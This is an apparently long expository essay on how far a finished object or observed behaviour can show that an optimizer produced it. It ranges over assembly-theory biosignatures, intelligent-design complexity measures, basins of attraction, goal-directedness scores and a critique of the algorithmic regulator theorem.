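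For molecules, the basic parts are chemical bonds, and two bonds join by sharing an atom. A silicate group, SiO4, has one silicon atom bonded to four oxygen atoms. Joining two silicon–oxygen bonds makes SiO2, and joining two copies of SiO2 at the silicon makes SiO4. That gives an assembly index of 2, although adding the bonds one at a time would take three steps. A molecule with 16 bonds can have an index as low as 4, if every step doubles the structure, or as high as 15, if nothing can be reused.

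The index resembles Kolmogorov complexity, but joining is the only operation it allows. *Formalising the Pathways to Life Using Assembly Spaces* explains that this restriction makes the index computable for every finite object. But like a file compressor, the index captures little besides repeated parts, so it would miss the pattern in the digits of pi.

In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall, Mathis and colleagues proposed using the index to detect life. They modelled undirected chemistry as a random walk through a branching tree, in which the number of possible products grows quickly with each step. In this model, even the most likely molecule with an index between 15 and 20 has a probability of about 1 in 10^23, or 76 bits. That is roughly one molecule in a mole of material, far too few to detect.

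The number of copies matters because a single complex molecule could be a fluke, while thousands of identical ones need an explanation. *Assembly theory and its relationship with computational complexity* combines the two quantities in a formula for the total "assembly" of a sample:

A = sum over i of e^(a_i) × (n_i - 1) / N

Here a_i is the index of the i-th kind of object, n_i is its number of copies, and N is the total number of objects. A kind with only one copy contributes nothing. If the number of copies stays the same, each additional joining step multiplies a kind's contribution by e, or about 2.7.

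Marshall and colleagues also found a way to estimate the index without knowing a molecule's structure. They broke up more than 100 known molecules in a mass spectrometer and found that the number of distinct fragments had a correlation of 0.89 with the index. They then applied the method to mixtures, some of them blinded, that included bacteria, beer, laboratory imitations of early Earth chemistry, and a meteorite.

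Only samples from living things produced estimates above about 15. Bay sediment and some of the Scotch whisky fell below that level, so a low reading doesn't rule out life. Marshall and colleagues claimed that a high reading establishes that either life or technology made the molecules.

Hector Zenil and colleagues have argued for years that the assembly index adds nothing to older measures. *On the salient limitations of the methods of assembly theory* (Uthamacumaran, Abrahão, Zenil and colleagues, 2024) disputes its use for classifying biosignatures. *Assembly Theory Reduced to Shannon Entropy* (2024), also from Zenil's group, argues that simple statistical algorithms make the index redundant and that molecular length alone reproduces the separation between organic and inorganic compounds.

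Later work by Cronin's own group partly supports the point about size. In *Molecular assembly as a universal biosignature measurable by mass spectrometry*, Rutter, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that the number of bonds accounts for 64% to 74% of the variation in the index across three databases, on logarithmic scales. But size is a less convincing explanation for the results on mixtures, because nearly all the ions Marshall and colleagues examined in them had a mass-to-charge ratio between 300 and 500.

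Minerals provide a more direct challenge. In *Molecular assembly indices of mineral heteropolyanions*, Hazen, Burns and colleagues (2024) calculated the index for clusters of atoms that are thought to assemble in water or molten rock before a crystal forms. The counting method behind the threshold of 15 gives an index of 20 for a uranium-bearing cluster in the mineral ewingite and 21 for a cluster in ilmajokite. A stricter method, which usually gives slightly lower numbers, gives 18 for both.

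Ewingite is an imperfect counterexample because it forms when older minerals oxidize, and photosynthesis produced much of the oxygen in Earth's atmosphere. Its structure is also uncertain, and an alternative version would need at least 16 steps. Ilmajokite is a stronger case because it forms without any biological influence. Hazen and colleagues conclude that an index of 15 or more is not an unambiguous sign of life.

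Walker, Mathis and colleagues (2024), in *Experimentally measured assembly indices are required to determine the threshold for life*, reply that their threshold comes from measurements on organic molecules with covalent bonds, while the mineral values are theoretical. This is a reasonable defence of the experiment, but it narrows the original claim by Marshall and colleagues that the method could reveal living systems whatever elements they were made of. Using a threshold that applies only to organic molecules requires some knowledge of the chemistry life might use.

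The threshold is also close to the index of some molecules known to form without life. *Challenge-Based Funding to Spark Origins Breakthroughs* (2025) lists the amino acid tryptophan, with an index of 14, among the most complex of these molecules. Other sources give tryptophan an index of 11 or 12, depending on the counting method. The same paper proposes challenging chemists to make detectable amounts of high-index molecules from simple ingredients in a single pot. Success would show that the threshold is too low, while repeated failure would support the threshold better than a calculation about random joining does.

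Supporters of the theory still use the threshold. *Assembly Spaces* (2026) describes it as an empirical result from one dataset, in which every molecule with an index above 15 and more than 10,000 copies was biological. *Metrology of Complexity* (2026) treats extending the measurements to minerals and polymers as future work. Rutter and colleagues, who don't cite the mineral study, keep the threshold at about 15 and train a machine-learning model to estimate the index using data from the simpler mass spectrometers likely to fly on space missions.

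Rutter and colleagues also compared about 500,000 natural products with nearly 100 million molecules from PubChem, a general chemical database that includes synthetic drugs. The natural products had a lower average index than PubChem molecules with the same number of bonds. So at a given size, a higher index doesn't make a molecule more likely to be biological. Rutter and colleagues suggest that some of the highest-scoring PubChem molecules could serve as signs of technology instead.

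The threshold is only as reliable as the baseline used to set it. The random walk leaves out much of what real chemistry favours, such as the way some clusters assemble by themselves. *Proto-Biosignatures and Planetary Geochemical Metabolism*, from August 2026, argues that molecular complexity is ambiguous unless the geochemical surroundings are known. The index would then be one piece of evidence among several, to be weighed against what lifeless chemistry could produce where the sample came from.

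### Genomes and the argument for design

Supporters of intelligent design make a similar inference about living things themselves. Winston Ewert, William Dembski and Robert Marks proposed a measure called algorithmic specified complexity (ASC):

ASC of x = -log2 P(x) - K(x given C)

P is the probability distribution under the chance hypothesis, and C is the context, meaning background knowledge that can shorten the description of x. This is almost the same as randomness deficiency, except that the program receives C instead of P. The same proof shows that if x comes from P and C was fixed beforehand, the probability that the ASC is at least a bits is at most 2^-a. For the hash string, with coin tossing as P and SHA-256 as C, the ASC is about 40 bits.

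Dembski had earlier used only the probability term and separately required that the event be "specified", or recognizable as special. Devine (2009), in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Critique of Statistical Arguments for Intelligent Design*, objects that this method gives the same score to 200 heads in a row and to a particular sequence of 180 heads and 20 tails. Randomness deficiency distinguishes them, because the first sequence can be described in about 8 bits, saving about 192, while the second typically saves about 100. Devine credits Wesley Elsberry and Jeffrey Shallit with suggesting that deficiency would be a better measure. ASC has nearly the form these critics recommended.

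The mathematics of ASC is sound, but the bound applies only to the chosen baseline distribution, P. Suppose a copying error duplicates a gene of 1,000 bases. Each base carries 2 bits, so writing out the second copy would take 2,000 bits, but an instruction to copy the first takes fewer than 100. If P makes all DNA sequences equally likely, the duplication adds more than 1,900 bits of ASC. This rules out the possibility that the bases came together independently, but no biologist believes they did. Gene duplication is a familiar type of mutation that requires neither a designer nor natural selection.

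Wolfram's coloured blocks show that selection can produce a row with high ASC. The final row has 101 cells in four possible colours, so any particular row has a probability of 2^-202 if all rows are equally likely. Describing the three blocks takes perhaps 30 bits, which leaves an ASC of about 170. Random mutation and selection produced the row after about 4,000 mutations. This doesn't violate the bound, because the process didn't make all rows equally likely. Each attempt started from the best rule so far, and even without selection, the rules would produce some rows more often than others.

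A defender of design could correctly object that Wolfram chose the target, but natural selection doesn't need anyone to choose one, because some variants leave more offspring than others. A large ASC relative to random sequences doesn't show whether small, useful steps led to a particular biological structure. Biologists investigate that harder question by studying related species, mutations and intermediate forms.

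The bound counts against evolution only if P is the probability of the genome under evolution, including mutation, inheritance and selection over billions of years, and nobody can calculate that probability. Devine cites much the same objection from Elsberry and Shallit, that Dembski's original test offers no reliable way to assess the probabilities it needs.

Devine also criticizes the order of Dembski's test, which considers natural laws first, then chance, and infers design if neither seems to explain the object. An observer who doesn't yet know the right natural explanation will reject natural laws. Chance is then easy to rule out, because most natural objects are highly ordered, so the test infers design by default. Devine would rule out chance first and then compare natural laws with design on equal terms. This is fairer, but a randomness test can't compare natural laws with design.

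Dembski also claimed that natural processes can't increase the kind of information found in living things, and proposed this as a fourth law of thermodynamics. Devine replies that if "information" means randomness deficiency, the proposed law adds nothing to the second law. Order can still increase in part of a system, as it does when water freezes. The Earth receives low-entropy light from the Sun, so it is not a closed system, and living things use this energy to build ordered structures.

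A deep genome isn't evidence for design either, since depth rules out only a quick origin. Delahaye and Vidal describe evolution as a computation with memory, in which DNA preserves the results of earlier generations so that later ones don't have to start over.

Natural selection is an optimizer in the broad sense, although it has no foresight. Suppose an observer had a good baseline for mutation and inheritance without selection, and showed that a genome was far too well adapted to have arisen that way. The observer would have correctly detected an optimizer, but would not have shown that it was a mind.

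A feature is evidence for a mind only if foresight makes it likely and selection does not. A planner can accept several useless or harmful steps for a later gain, while selection tends to remove harmful steps and cannot favour useless ones for what they might lead to. But a finished genome may not show which steps led to it, or whether they were useful at the time.

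## Watching behaviour over time and under disturbance

A finished object shows only where a process ended, but an observer who watches the process also sees where it started and how it responds to disturbances.

This largely solves the problem of targets chosen after the fact. Suppose a ball comes to rest in one metre of a valley 100 metres wide. The observer can now name that metre as the target and release the ball from somewhere else. If the ball were equally likely to stop anywhere, it would return to the same metre 1 time in 100. Ten returns in a row would have a probability of 10^-20, which is 66 bits of evidence against that baseline. Similarly, someone who suspected that the 40 zeros in the hash of our 256-bit string were a coincidence could ask its maker for another string.

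### Basins and targets

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move toward a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when something disturbs it on the way. This definition depends mainly on recovery from disturbance, whereas bits of optimization measure how improbable the final state is.

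A ball in a valley qualifies because it ends up at the bottom wherever in the valley it starts, even if someone pushes it while it is rolling. But a barrier halfway down will stop the ball, and it won't roll at all if someone carves it into a cube. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because it can lift the ball over the barrier. The robot also makes the system fragile in new ways, since cutting one wire may disable the robot.

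In Flint's example of building a house, a team of builders works in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If someone sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up a new one the next day. An observer who tried many such disturbances would learn a good deal about the builders' target, including details that the finished house alone doesn't show. If the builders replace a missing wall but ignore a pile of sand that someone has moved, the wall was part of the target and the position of the sand probably wasn't.

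Many systems fail the test. If you move one billiard ball while several are bouncing around a table, they will all probably come to rest somewhere else. A satellite that gets a small push stays in its new orbit rather than returning to the old one.

Flint also describes a short program that calculates the square root of 2 by starting with a guess x and repeatedly adjusting it to reduce (x² - 2)². The program can still reach 1.414 after someone overwrites the guess mid-run. Flint treats every number the computer can store as part of the basin, but with the step size in the essay's code, the basin is roughly the positive numbers up to 15.8. Changing the guess to -1 leads to -1.414, and changing it to 100 makes the guesses grow without limit. An observer who tried only small changes wouldn't discover either boundary.

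Another test is whether a tiny change can give the system a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the valley instead. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley to change where the ball ends up. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells. Flint suggests that being easy to retarget may be close to what people mean by being an agent.

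### Attractors, bottle caps and systems that never settle

By Flint's definition, the ball in the valley is an optimizing system even without the robot, and so is any other simple system with an attractor. Dovetail accepts this consequence, and Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree, with the ball near the weak end. Recovery is therefore evidence of an optimizer only in this broad sense. To find evidence of an agent, the observer has to try disturbances that a simple mechanism wouldn't overcome. A commenter on Filan's bottle cap post imagined a superintelligent cap with manufacturing arms and the goal of staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap stays on in a narrow range of circumstances, but this one would stay on even if people worked hard to remove it.

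An ordinary bottle cap isn't even a weak optimizer of water retention under Flint's definition. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target set is no smaller than the basin. If someone moves a water molecule outside, nothing brings it back. But the observer has to think of trying that disturbance. If they only shook the bottle, the water would stay inside every time, which could look like recovery.

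Flint responds differently to Filan's question about whether a liver optimizes its owner's bank balance. The person and the surrounding economy together form an optimizing system, but Flint thinks that asking which part does the optimizing is like asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. This avoids an absurd answer about the liver, but it doesn't identify which part of a system is responsible for the result. Removing a part and seeing what changes may help identify it.

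Some systems never settle down. An ergodic system eventually comes close to every state available to it, so it will reach any target if the observer waits long enough. For example, 20 gas molecules moving around a box are all in the left half about one millionth of the time. Someone who saw them then might think that something had gathered them there, but a longer record would show them spreading out again.

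The laws of physical systems are often ergodic, yet we regularly see behaviour in them that looks like optimization. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization can be a temporary property. Flint similarly allows for the builders' chamber eventually running out of power and decaying into a uniform gas. One remedy is to ask only whether a system heads for its target up to some time T. The observer must choose T sensibly, since the house won't exist after an hour or after a million years.

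### Comparing a goal with a mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes two ways to predict what something will do. We can work it out from the thing's physical make-up, or we can treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this choice into a statistical comparison. They describe a "device" by a rule that leads directly from inputs to outputs, and an "agent" by what it optimizes. If both are equally likely beforehand,

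P(agent given the behaviour) = A / (A + D)

where A is the average probability of the behaviour over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average for devices.

In the experiments, a triangle moves around a grid that contains walls and four coloured balloons. An agent takes a shortest route to one of the balloons, apart from occasional mistakes. A device chooses each move using only its previous move and the kind of square in front of it, and it can also make mistakes. There are 4 possible previous moves and 6 kinds of square, so there are 24 situations and 4^24 (about 280 trillion) possible devices.

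The table gives minus the natural logarithm of A and D for six paths, so the lower number marks the better explanation:

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning on meeting a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
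| Heading for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The direct route favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The clumsy route favours an agent even more, because it is longer and the balloon is harder to reach.

These results depend heavily on which agents the observer considers. The 30.3 for the path that changes direction assumes that agents can switch goals. Without that assumption the figure is 92.1, and the device becomes the better explanation. The experiment also didn't include the goal of avoiding walls, which someone might attribute to the wall-follower.

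The random path shows a different weakness. The method gives a 92% probability that a device produced it. But a model in which every move is equally likely gives any 100-step path a probability of 4^-100, or 138.6 in the table's units, and this explains the path better than either the agent or the device hypothesis. Comparing agents with devices therefore still requires a baseline.

Orseau and colleagues propose giving shorter descriptions of a system's behaviour more weight. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "heat when it is too cold" is about as short as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The neural network that chose moves for the go program AlphaGo is more clearly goal-directed, because describing it mechanically takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes a few words.

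This advantage is limited if computing time isn't penalized. A device's program can contain a general-purpose planner and a goal, so it needs to be longer than the agent's description by at most the length of the planner. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing slow programs. But the agent's description isn't penalized for the time its planning takes, so nearly everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty on the length of the agent's goal. This seems arbitrary, and their experiments don't test it.

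### Scoring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a goal predicts a system's actions than random guessing does. For each candidate goal, they construct a model that pursues it with varying reliability and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single decision, the model chooses each action with a probability proportional to

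e^(b × expected utility of the action)

At b = 0 the model acts at random, and as b grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. The score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, is

MEG = max over b of the average of [ln(model's probability of the action taken) - ln(1 / number of actions)]

With several decisions, the terms for each one are added together.

Suppose a mouse that can go left or right runs toward a piece of cheese 80% of the time. The best model does the same, with an average log probability of -0.50. Guessing at random gives -0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always runs to the cheese scores 0.69. In bits, these scores are 0.28 and 1 per run, so an observer would need about 36 runs of the first mouse to collect 10 bits of evidence against random movement. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because b can be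 negative.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. The best policy for a single goal square scored 37.8. The score was 16.8 when the goal covered three squares and 18.9 when it covered four. A wider goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to.

They also searched for the goal that best explained the behaviour, without giving the algorithm the real one. The scores stayed between 32 and 36 however wide the real goal was. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its behaviour better than the real one did. An observer can therefore infer the wrong goal even when the agent is behaving optimally.

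To use the measure, the observer also has to be able to run other policies in the same environment and find out what they would have achieved, so a recording isn't enough. The choice of variables matters too. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes, so MacDermott and colleagues say it wouldn't be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it outputs.

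*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* raises the case of a mouse in a maze with no cheese. All routes are equally good, so a mouse that is searching hard and one that is wandering both score zero. That is reasonable for a measure of evidence, but a score of zero then doesn't show that the mouse has no goal. A more serious objection is about how precisely to state the goal. A mouse that always reaches the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The paper concludes that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. As with the choice of baseline, though, the score is a fact about the behaviour once the observer has fixed the goal and the variables.

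Later work tries to account for what a system can do and what it believes. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a model's abilities, then scores its performance on a scale where 0 means random performance and 1 means full use of those abilities. A model that is bad at measuring blocks won't build the best possible tower, but it can still score 1 by doing as well as its abilities allow.

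Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with. A commenter on Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* imagines Alice, who has always lived in a room with a button. People outside have convinced her that pressing it creates nice paintings, but it destroys them. Alice presses it regularly because she likes paintings, yet an observer who knows what the button does might conclude that she wants to destroy them. In 2025, Bellot and colleagues proved that when an agent's model of the world differs from the real environment, the differences strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from behaviour. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites this result and judges behaviour relative to an agent's internal beliefs, which requires looking inside the agent.

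### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. They pair the system with an imagined environment that sends it inputs, receives its outputs and sometimes produces a success signal. The system counts as perfectly rational for that environment if no other behaviour would be more likely to produce at least one success. The imagined environment represents what the system believes and wants, so it need not resemble the real one.

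Their main theorem is that every deterministic behaviour is the only optimal one for some environment of this kind. For a given behaviour, one such environment makes every input possible, gives each step that matches the behaviour a 1/2 probability of bringing success, and rules out success after the first step that doesn't match. A system that always matches the behaviour is certain to succeed eventually, while any other system might never succeed. By the same reasoning, a rock is perfectly rational if we suppose it believes that moving would rule out success.

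McGregor and colleagues see this as a challenge to attempts, such as *Agents and Devices*, to recognize agents by their behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, which contains the proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from other systems even in principle.

The theorem shows that a test fails if it checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour. But the environment in the proof has to contain a complete copy of the behaviour, so describing that environment takes about as many bits as describing the behaviour. The remedy is to count the bits needed to describe the goal, as with a ranking invented to put one particular string first. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to judge whether one set of beliefs and goals is a better explanation than another.

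In this framework, random behaviour can be the only optimal behaviour only if the system has some limitation, such as a lack of memory. For example, a driver might have to take the second of two identical exits but be unable to remember passing the first. Always turning off fails, and so does never turning off. Tossing a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best the driver can do. Randomness is therefore not always evidence that a system has no goal.

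The framework also shows how an observer could mistake good decisions for errors. Suppose a system needs to succeed only once and can't tell whether it already has. There is a 90% chance that it has, in which case action A would bring a second success. If it hasn't, it needs action B to succeed. The system should choose B because a second success doesn't count, but an observer might expect A because it suits the more likely situation.

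### The lookup-table objection

Even if a goal is the best explanation of a system's behaviour, the system may contain nothing that represents the goal. For any finite record of behaviour, there is a lookup table (a list of situations and the response to each) that reproduces it exactly without planning, so we can't tell from the record alone what mechanism produced the behaviour.

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* replies that a table grows with the number of its entries, while a program that calculates the responses doesn't have to. Choosing one of four moves takes 2 bits, so a table for N situations takes about 2N bits. The 24 situations in *Agents and Devices* therefore need 48 bits. If the response instead depends on everything the system has seen so far, and it sees one of six kinds of square at each step, the table soon becomes enormous:

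| Steps seen so far | Possible histories | Size of the table |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7,776 | 15,552 bits |
| 10 | 60 million | 121 million bits |
| 20 | 3.7 × 10^15 | 7.3 × 10^15 bits |
| 100 | 6.5 × 10^77 | 1.3 × 10^78 bits |

Suppose a program that plans its moves takes 10,000 bits, however many situations it meets. A table that lists one of four moves for each situation takes 2 bits per entry, so the program is shorter than the table once there are more than 5,000 situations. Compressing the table only raises this threshold. If one move is right in 90% of situations and the other three are equally common in the rest, an efficient code needs about 0.63 bits per entry, and the program becomes shorter at about 16,000 situations.

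The observer can count only the situations in which they have seen a response. After 1,000 situations, the table takes 2,000 bits and is a shorter explanation than the planner, which takes 10,000 bits. After 6,000 situations, the table takes 12,000 bits, so the planner is the shorter explanation.

This argument counts against large tables but not against many other mechanisms without goals. For example, the wall-following rule takes at most 48 bits and works on a grid of any size. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* describes a broader conjecture, that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* discusses what conditions would make this true, but Dovetail still calls the conjecture "pre-formal".

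Nobody could fill in a table of 60 million entries correctly by luck, so some process must have worked out what each one should be. The table wouldn't be an agent, but its good behaviour would still be evidence of an optimizer somewhere in its history.

### Other environments and internal structure

A table of limited size can't have an entry for every situation. This is one reason to check whether a process keeps reaching the same goal in other environments, a test Altair proposes in *Draft*. Suppose a system faces 20 new situations, and in each one only one of four moves leads toward the goal. A table that has no entries for these situations and chooses at random would get them all right with probability 4^-20, or 2^-40, which is also the probability that a random string's hash begins with 40 zero bits.

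Environments are most useful when rival explanations predict different behaviour in them. If a mouse has always found cheese on the right, "go right" and "get the cheese" explain its past behaviour equally well. Moving the cheese to the left would distinguish them, and offering a different kind of cheese would help show how specific the mouse's goal is. Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a real agent may lack the knowledge or ability it needs in an unfamiliar place.

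Altair's other check is to inspect the system's internal structure, which Filan also favours. Some definitions call a system an optimizer if treating it as one is the only useful way to predict it, but Filan points out that these stop applying once someone can compute the system's behaviour from its source code. Inspection could also reveal an optimizer before anyone runs it, which would be valuable if running it might be dangerous.

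Of these two checks, only success in other environments counts as evidence from outputs, and someone with only a fossil or a single hash string cannot test even that.

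## Comparing the output with and without the suspected optimizer

An observer who can switch off part of a system can compare the system's output with and without that part. In *The Algorithmic Regulator*, Ruffini (2025) makes this comparison using Kolmogorov complexity. Ruffini argues that if the output is much simpler with the part running, the part very likely contains a model of the rest of the system, and we can treat it as if it had a goal.

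The idea goes back to the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who claimed in 1970 that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Critics have complained that their definitions of "good" and "model" are loose and that their proof doesn't clearly establish that claim. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, add that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model.

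Control theory has a stricter result, the Internal Model Principle. In its classic form, which covers linear systems, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them, such as an oscillator for a steady hum. Ruffini wants a result that covers any regulator, however imperfect, and that an observer can apply to a single episode.

### A thermostat, on and off

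Ruffini treats the world W and the regulator R as two deterministic programs that exchange signals for N steps. During this time the world outputs a string of N bits. The observer needs this output twice, once with R running and once with a "null" regulator that sends only zeros. The gap between them is

D = K(output with R off) - K(output with R on)

and R counts as a good regulator if D is greater than zero.

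If R is a thermostat, the world consists of the house, the heater, the occupants and the weather, and the output is a record of the indoor temperature. Ruffini's set-up has no random noise, so the program W must contain every change in the weather that affects the record. The record takes many bits to describe when the thermostat is off and the temperature follows the weather, but fewer when the thermostat keeps the temperature near the chosen setting.

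To put a rough number on D, suppose the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. Each halving of their spread then saves one bit per reading. A thermostat that cuts the spread to a quarter saves 2 bits per reading, or 17,520 bits over a year of hourly readings.

Ruffini defines a model by mutual algorithmic information, the number of bits saved by describing two things together:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R)

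R contains a model of W if M(W:R) exceeds zero by more than a small logarithmic term, meaning that knowing R shortens the description of W. R can meet this condition with much less than a working copy of W. A simple thermostat turns the heater on below one temperature and off above another, so the room's temperature keeps cycling between the two and falls short of the Internal Model Principle's standard of perfect regulation. Ruffini still credits the thermostat with a very compressed model, because its rule reflects that heating warms the room and that the room responds slowly.

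### Deriving the bound

The proof starts with the monkey who types random programs. If the monkey's typing has produced the output x, the probability that a particular program p was responsible is 2^-(length of p) divided by m(x), the total weight of all programs that output x. By the coding theorem, m(x) equals 2^-K(x) up to a constant factor, so

P(p given x) = 2^(K(x) - length of p), up to a constant factor

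A world and a regulator together amount to one program, which consists of their shortest joint description and some fixed instructions for running one against the other. Writing C for a constant that may differ from line to line, this gives

P(W,R given x) ≤ C × 2^(K(x) - K(W,R))

By the definition of mutual information, the exponent equals

K(x) - K(W) - K(R) + M(W:R)

The off run now puts a lower limit on K(W). Anyone who has W can run it with the null regulator and obtain the off output, so W must be at least as complex as that output, apart from a constant. Replacing K(W) with the complexity of the off output turns K(x) - K(W) into -D. The exponent is therefore at most M(W:R) - D - K(R), plus a constant. Ruffini drops K(R), which is never negative, and arrives at the main theorem:

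P(W,R given x) ≤ C × 2^(M(W:R) - D)

According to Ruffini, a large gap is strong evidence against any explanation in which the world and the regulator share little information. If the gap D is 100 bits and a world and regulator share only 20 bits, the probability of that pair is at most C × 2^-80.

### What the bound leaves open

The algebra is correct, but dropping K(R) hides something important. R can't share more information than it contains, so M(W:R) is at most K(R) plus a constant. Keeping K(R) in the exponent therefore gives a tighter bound:

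P(W,R given x) ≤ C × 2^-D

This holds for every pair with a gap of D, however much information the two programs share. A large gap requires a complex world, which makes each individual pair improbable even when the mutual information is high.

Ruffini also claims that the total probability of low mutual information shrinks exponentially:

P(M(W:R) ≤ D - k given the observations) ≤ C × 2^-k

This doesn't follow from the theorem, which limits the probability of each pair but not the number of pairs. A huge number of individually improbable pairs can have a large total probability.

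Ruffini's claim is false. For each N-bit string z, consider the world "if the regulator's first signal is 1, print N zeros; otherwise print z", together with a regulator that always sends 1. All these worlds print zeros with the regulator on, but with it off each prints its own z. Nearly every z has a complexity of about N, so D is also about N. The regulator is so simple that it can share only a few bits with any world. Describing one of these pairs takes about N bits, so its probability is 2^-N, up to a constant factor. But there are 2^N such pairs, so their total probability doesn't shrink as N grows, whereas Ruffini's claim would put it at roughly 2^-N.

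The thermostat is also a counterexample to the claim. Its rule might take 500 bits to write down, so it can share at most about 500 bits of information with the world, yet D was 17,520 bits. If the claim were true, the probability of finding that such a simple device had produced such a large gap would be around 2^-17,000. But the gap is unsurprising, because the thermostat measures the temperature as it runs, so the same rule would work in almost any weather without having to contain a description of it.

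A second claim in the paper has the same flaw. Ruffini argues that an output x is exponentially unlikely to come from a program much longer than K(x). By the proof, at most C × 2^(b - K(x)) programs of length b output x, and each has a probability of about 2^(K(x) - b). Multiplying the two gives a constant, which does not shrink as b grows. For example, each long program that prints a million zeros is improbable, but there are many such programs.

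The journal version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2026) repeats both claims. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) goes further and concludes from the theorem, without mentioning probability, that a regulator "carries a model of what it regulates".

### One simple output is not enough

Some negative results in the paper's appendix don't depend on the faulty step and bear more directly on whether outputs alone can reveal an optimizer. Ruffini shows that a single simple output doesn't establish that the world and the regulator share any information.

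Suppose the observer knows R and learns that the output was simple. This always rules out at least one candidate world, a program that prints its own code, because that output is as complex as the program. But it may not rule out many more. Eliminating one of 2^100 candidates would shorten the description of the true world by only about 10^-30 bits.

In one of Ruffini's examples, the world calculates an arbitrarily complicated quantity, multiplies it by the regulator's signal, and prints the result. If the regulator sends only zeros, the output is all zeros. The observer learns that the world's program ends with a multiplication or something similar, but learns nothing about the calculation before it.

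Another example is a world that contains a random string of a million bits. It prints that string unless the regulator's first 20 signals are all zeros, in which case it prints a million zeros. A regulator may happen to begin with 20 zeros and then do something unrelated to the world. The output is then as simple as possible, although the two programs share almost no information.

As they stand, these two examples defeat a test based on one output but not the on/off comparison. The null regulator also sends zeros, so both runs give the same output, D is zero, and the comparison correctly shows that the regulator made no difference. But if 20 ones silence the second world instead, the off run prints the random string and D rises to about a million bits, even though the two programs still share almost nothing. A regulator that tossed coins would send the right signal about once in a million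 attempts, so the signal gives about 20 bits of evidence that somebody chose it on purpose.

Changing which signal counts as "off" can also create a gap. If the null regulator sent ones, the multiplying world would output its complicated quantity in the off run, and a regulator that sent zeros would get a large D with no change to its program.

In Ruffini's third example, the regulator and the observations together reveal the world, but the regulator alone reveals nothing about it. Let the regulator R and the observer's knowledge from the outputs E be independent random strings, and let the world W be their XOR, which has a 1 wherever R and E differ and a 0 wherever they match. For instance, if R is 0110 and E is 1010, then W is 1100. Someone who has both R and E can compute W, but someone who has only R knows nothing about W, just as the coin tosses that scrambled Bennett's text reveal nothing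 about the text.

This can happen on a large scale only if the observations contain as much information as the world. Full records of the outputs might contain that much, but the two complexities used to calculate D do not, since each takes only about 20 bits to state for outputs of a million bits.

### When a gap does show shared information

Ruffini also describes two special cases in which a simple output is informative. In the first, the world prints the XOR of a hidden random string z and the regulator's signal, so the output is all zeros only if the regulator sends exactly z. If somebody chose the regulator without knowing z, and its signals are as varied as coin tosses, the chance that it makes the output at least D bits simpler than its full length is at most 2^(1-D). For D = 40, that is about 1 in 550 billion.

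The following table compares this world with the earlier ones, using random strings of a million bits and ignoring amounts of a few dozen bits:

| World | Regulator's signal | K with R on | K with R off | Gap D | Shared information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies a random string by the signal | All zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes quiet after 20 zeros | Begins with 20 zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
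| Goes quiet after 20 ones | Begins with 20 ones | 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Prints the XOR of a random string and the signal | The same random string | 0 | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |

The last two worlds produce the same outputs in both runs, so an observer who has only those outputs can't tell whether the regulator shares a million bits with the world or almost none. The observer also has to know how the world responds to other signals.

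In the second special case, anyone who has W and the on output can work out R. This means that

K(output with R on) ≥ K(R) - M(W:R), apart from a small logarithmic term

If the regulator contains 5,000 bits and the output only 100, the two programs must share about 4,900 bits. A thermostat doesn't satisfy this condition. Many different thermostats would produce the same steady temperature, so the one that was running can't be identified from the record.

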